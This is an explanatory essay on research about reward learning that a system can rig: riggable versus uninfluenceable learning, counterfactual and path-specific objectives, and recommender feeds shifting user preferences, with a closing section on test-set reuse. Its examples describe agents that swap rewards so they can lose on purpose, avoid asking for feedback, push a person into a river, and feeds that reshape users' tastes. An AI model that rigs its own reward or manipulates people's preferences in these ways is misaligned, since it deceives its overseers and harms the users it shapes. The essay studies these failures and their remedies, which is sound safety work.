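*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a reward function while already acting to maximize it. Such a system may be able to steer its learning toward a reward that is easy to earn. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed in, so it brings a reward of 10, while medicine brings 1.

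How much the child can steer the outcome depends on how the parents would answer.

| What the child believes about the parents | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and both answers are equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | The same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, 50% for each career | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each, perhaps a different answer | Unriggable but influenceable |
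| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

Learning is *riggable* if the system's actions can change which reward function it will learn on average. In the bottom row, the child determines the result by choosing whom to ask. An assistant could do the same if it could choose when to ask a user what she wants, and knew that she requests reports in the morning and clips late at night.

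Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the system can discover but not change. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

Here h is the history of what the system has done and seen, μ is a possible world, and the sum runs over all possible worlds. The history affects the learned reward R only as evidence about which world is real. In the top row, the parents have already decided, and asking either of them reveals the answer.

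The middle row fails this test. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor. If a fact about this world made one career right, both parents would have to give the same answer. But asking the mother makes banking certain to be right, and asking the father does the same for medicine. The child still can't favor banking, because each parent is equally likely to recommend it.

A chess example in the paper shows that a system can manipulate even unriggable learning. A coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black, and the program is supposed to be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance that the reward is for a white win is one-half whether or not the program swaps them, so the learning is unriggable. But the program will swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

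A feed could similarly turn some readers into clip lovers and an equal number of clip lovers into readers, which would leave the average inferred reward unchanged.

Riggable learning can also lead a system to act against every reward function it might learn. Suppose the parents disagree as in the bottom row, and asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 that medicine would bring. Yet asking her is worse than asking the father under either career's reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a system with unriggable learning never makes this kind of sacrifice if it maximizes the expected value of the reward it will learn. They also prove that if the learning is riggable, there is always some relabeling of the reward functions that leads the system to make such a sacrifice.

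They also prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same best behavior, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. The counterpart may be strange, as in the example of the parents who answer independently, where one version gives the child 1.5 times the banking reward minus half the medical reward when both say banker. The target may therefore still be wrong even though uninfluenceable learning keeps the system from changing it.

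### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues explain their remedy with an example in which the reward is written on paper in an envelope. A system that must maximize the reward written there an hour ago can't affect its target, but one that must maximize the reward that will be there in an hour can write its own. Under their *counterfactual* method, the system must maximize the reward that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the system on. It can still tamper with the envelope, but this no longer changes what it is supposed to maximize.

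To apply the method, designers choose a default policy π, such as doing nothing. For each possible world μ, they work out what would happen under that policy and what the original learning process would conclude:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h).

The sum runs over all histories h that the default policy could produce. Because the system's actual behavior doesn't appear in the formula, the new learning process is uninfluenceable.

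The researchers tested this in a small grid. Money lies one step north of the starting square and a stethoscope one step south. The father stands one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The default policy walks east to the mother, so her answer counts as the correct one. An ordinary agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and if it asks neither, it weights the two careers equally.

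| How the parents answer | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independently, 50% for each career | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
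| They agree, but the agent doesn't know on what | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother for an answer it could already predict, because banking counts in full only after the agent hears it. The second row is more worrying because the agent has a reason not to ask at all. It could predict that both parents would say doctor, but the money still counts for half its value as long as it asks neither. A company that suspects its users regret their viewing habits has a similar reason not to survey them.

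These scores depend on the designers' choice of default. If the default policy had walked to the father, his answer would have been correct, and an agent that took the money in the top row would have failed. The method stops the agent from choosing between the parents because the designers make that choice when they set the default. The designers of a feed would also have to choose a default, whether the no-system baseline or another, and people may disagree about which is right.

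The method also requires a lot of causal knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the agent has an accurate model of how its actions, the world and the learning process are connected, and of how probable each outcome is. The grid has only four possible combinations of answers, but applying the method to a feed would require knowing what each user would have come to want without it, which nobody can observe once that person has used it. A comparison group can show what users would have wanted on average, but not what a particular user would have wanted.

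Another drawback is that people can't easily correct the system later. Armstrong and colleagues argue that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the system can influence those modifications. Designers would have to settle much in advance, including what exactly counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to change.

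### Leaving changed preferences out of the score

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) treat the counterfactual method as one case of a more general approach. They divide the world into an ordinary part, which the system may use to earn reward, and a *delicate state*. A state is delicate if it is hard to say what it should be and deliberately changing it could easily do harm. A person's preferences fit this description, since few designers would want to specify which tastes or political views users should have.

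A *path-specific objective* counts only the reward that reaches the system by approved causal paths. An action can raise engagement directly, for example by showing someone a good report, or indirectly, by changing what the person likes. To remove the indirect part, the designers calculate the reward as if preferences had developed under a default policy:

score(a) = E[reward after action a, with preferences set to what they would be under the default].

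In the constructed example, the average item on the clip-heavy feed scores 7.4 on its users' changed ratings and 4.2 on the original ones. The average item on the report-heavy feed scores 5.8 and 5.4. An ordinary objective therefore favors the clip-heavy feed, and a path-specific one favors the report-heavy feed.

Designers can estimate the default preferences by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how preferences normally change, or assuming people keep the preferences they have at the start. Farquhar and colleagues consider simulating a trusted policy the most principled choice, but it requires a good model of how the whole system would have developed.

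In their smallest experiment, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point. A short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path. By that calculation the short route is worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one and earns 1 point.

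The researchers also scored the agents with an 11-point penalty for pushing, which neither agent had seen in training. The ordinary agent scored −1 and the path-specific agent 1. They then made the path-specific agent act at random 10 percent of the time, so that it occasionally pushed the person in by accident. When that happened, it took the short route, because the person was no longer in the way. Its average score was 0.9.

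Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, and it often is. If a user picks up a taste for clips from a friend, a feed that adapts will serve her better. But the feed would adapt in the same way if it had accidentally given her the taste itself, and her later choices would still be poor evidence of what she wanted before.

The other experiment uses the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues, in which people grow more interested in whatever they see. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but let the recommenders earn users' loyalty. They changed the score used to select recommenders so that it measured how well each would have done if users' interests had followed a default. Over 2,000 steps and 100 repetitions, all three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in interests. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15 percent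 longer.

The drift did not stop, though. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it showed people the same topics more often. Context swapping, the remedy that moves learners between copies of the environment, reduced drift at first by slowing the recommenders' early learning, but it later made them more accurate and so led to more drift by the end.

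### Removing the incentive without removing the effect

These results illustrate the main objection to both methods, that a system can change people without being rewarded for it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and their method is safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling, or even being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, because people withstand influence from many directions. But they know of no way to prove stability, and they give a case where it would fail. If the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalize him, a feed designed only to interest him will radicalize him.

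*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a subtler failure. A mobile game can sell expensive weapons by matching a new player against a stronger opponent who carries one. Suppose a longsword and a flashy, more expensive mace are equally good. Losing to an opponent with the mace convinces the player that maces are better, and also teaches them how to use one. The designers want to remove the first effect, so they have the system predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed.

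The system's data include no players who learned to use a mace but kept their original opinion, so the data can't show whether players buy the mace because they think it is better or because they know how to use it. If the system attributes the purchases to skill, changing the opinion back makes no difference to its prediction, and it goes on matching new players with mace carriers. A feed that changes both tastes and habits would pose the same difficulty. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) acknowledges that a reason to control one thing can produce the same decisions as a reason to control another.

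Collecting more data would not be enough because, as Farquhar and colleagues explain, experiments can't in general identify path-specific effects that last more than one step. The experimenters would need a person who had watched months of clips but whose preferences had developed as if she hadn't. Simulations can create such a person, but in real life researchers have to rely on assumptions. For a feed, the practical requirement in *Agent Incentives* (2021) is that click predictions describe the original user, without opinion changes caused by earlier posts. The paper that Armstrong and Gorman criticize suggests learning from only one post per user. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post says this would work but would severely limit the training data.

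Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that several of these remedies, including the counterfactual one, are especially ill-suited to recommenders. The remedies assume that people's hidden preferences don't affect what the system observes next. But a recommender that learns by trial and error has to observe clicks, which depend on those preferences. Rewarding it according to a frozen model of the user's tastes avoids this problem, but the model goes out of date. Someone who became interested in politics independently of the recommender would keep getting a feed suited to their old tastes.

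A fixed target can also push people away from the preferences it encodes. Carroll and colleagues group path-specific objectives with natural shifts reward. Under that reward, the assistant in the poet example still pushes Derek into a life he comes to hate. Because the assistant ignores his later unhappiness, it gets no reward for making him easier to please, but it also has one less reason to stop pushing him.

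In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (2023), Ward, Everitt and colleagues defend the path-specific approach by comparing it with penalties for changing people. A penalized system tries to keep preferences close to a baseline, so it may prevent someone from developing a new interest. A path-specific system has no reason to cause or prevent that change. Similarly, Krueger and colleagues often prefer a system with no incentive to change people to one with an incentive to keep them the same, because they don't want to stop good arguments from changing people's minds.

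The same commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post gives an example in which this indifference helps. A site suggests five posts in a row, and a visitor leaves as soon as they don't click on one. Posts about cats always have a 50 percent chance of a click. The first post about pandas has a 40 percent chance, but anyone who clicks on it becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post.

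| Five posts about | Expected clicks, including the changed taste | Expected clicks, ignoring the changed taste |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A system that maximizes clicks chooses pandas, while one that ignores the changed taste chooses cats. The method therefore prevents influence that is useful to the system only because the person has changed. It doesn't prevent influence that comes with content people already like, and Ward and colleagues concede that it doesn't address echo chambers. They suggest combining it with other safeguards, although adding a penalty would bring back some of the incentives they want to remove.

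A validator can accept both the defense and the objection. A path-specific objective reduces the system's incentive to produce misleading agreement, so it is worth using where designers can estimate it. But it doesn't make the resulting behavior clean evidence of what people value, so the validator still needs evidence from people whose behavior the system has not shaped.

### When the company does the steering

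Even if a company's feed has no incentive to influence people, the company can steer what it learns about them by testing a model on two groups and reporting only the one that fits. It also creates a less obvious problem if it repeatedly uses the same clean test to decide which models to keep.

Suppose engineers build 100 models, each of which correctly predicts 70 percent of people's choices. They test every model on the same 400 choices, one from each of 400 people who have never used the feed. Chance will typically shift a model's score by about 2.3 percentage points. If these chance errors are independent, the best of ten models will score about 73.5 percent on average, and the best of 100 about 75.7 percent. On 400 new people, the highest-scoring model would score 70 percent on average. Models that make similar predictions have similar chance errors, so the gap would be smaller, but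 the highest score is still likely to be too high.

The feed never influenced those 400 people, and none of the models trained on their choices. The score is still misleading because the company used it to choose the winning model. The problem gets worse if engineers adjust that model, test it again, and keep whatever raises the score. If they add the 400 people's choices to the training data, the test no longer shows how well the model predicts anyone else's.

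Repeatedly selecting systems for low prediction error can also favor influence when the same people take each test. Suppose a panel uses the app between quarterly tests, and a model predicts that its members will choose clips from a balanced menu 60 percent of the time. They do so 40 percent of the time in the first test, 50 percent in the second and 58 percent in the third. The model's error falls from 20 points to 2 even though nobody has changed the model. If the company runs several feeds with separate panels and keeps the one whose model has the smallest error, it may select the feed that moved its panel furthest toward the prediction.

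Population-based training selects in a similar way. Krueger and colleagues note that it has more control than most automated methods of tuning a learner, because it copies what the winners have learned as well as their settings, and does so many times in one run. A company that builds each release on the winner of the previous test does the same thing more slowly.

### Protecting a clean test

The simplest protection is to train models on data from one group of people, choose among them using data from a second, and test the final choice once on a third. Someone outside the product team should hold the third group's answers. If the model fails and engineers revise it in response, the third group has become part of the selection process, so the next version must be tested on a new group.

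Using different people for selection and the final test makes each estimate less precise. If 3,000 people each make one choice and 40 percent choose clips, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points. If the company splits them equally, the margin in each half is about 2.5 points. A small company may have too few people left for the final test to detect the changes it cares about.

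*Limited reuse* makes a test last longer. Instead of giving engineers exact scores, the person who holds the data can answer only "pass" or "fail" and limit the number of attempts. Ten such answers can occur in at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences. If engineers learn nothing else about the test group and follow a fixed procedure, they can therefore end up with at most 1,024 different models, however many they might have considered. In general, after k answers from a test with n people, the gap between the final model's score and its true accuracy is, with 95 percent confidence, at most

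√[(ln 40 + k · ln 2) / (2n)].

With 2,000 people, the limit is 3.0 points for a model chosen before any testing, 5.2 points after ten answers and 13.5 points after 100. The usual error would be smaller than these worst cases. The company would need about 5,800 people to bring the limit after ten answers back to 3.0 points. Engineers also can't learn from a "fail" whether the model was wrong about clips, reports or one group of users. They can look for the cause in the selection data, where exact scores do less harm.

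Limiting reuse doesn't keep the data up to date. If people without the feed chose clips 40 percent of the time when the company tested them but choose them 45 percent of the time two years later, a model that matches the old data will underestimate the current rate by 5 percentage points. If the company keeps selecting models for agreement with the old data, it will get better at describing how people used to choose.

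*Fresh participants* solve both problems, since their choices are current and no earlier model was selected to fit them. But recruiting them is expensive. A company that releases a version every month and tests each one on 1,500 new people needs 18,000 people a year. As the app spreads, people who have never used it become harder to find and less like its users. The company can draw on a holdout group instead, but each test uses up part of that group.

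New participants also can't show how people change over time. To look for preference shifts, the company can use a returning panel and compare each member's later choices with their earlier ones, while using new participants to test its model. If it changes the feed because of what the panel shows, it should check the new version on people outside the panel, since that version may suit only the panel's members.
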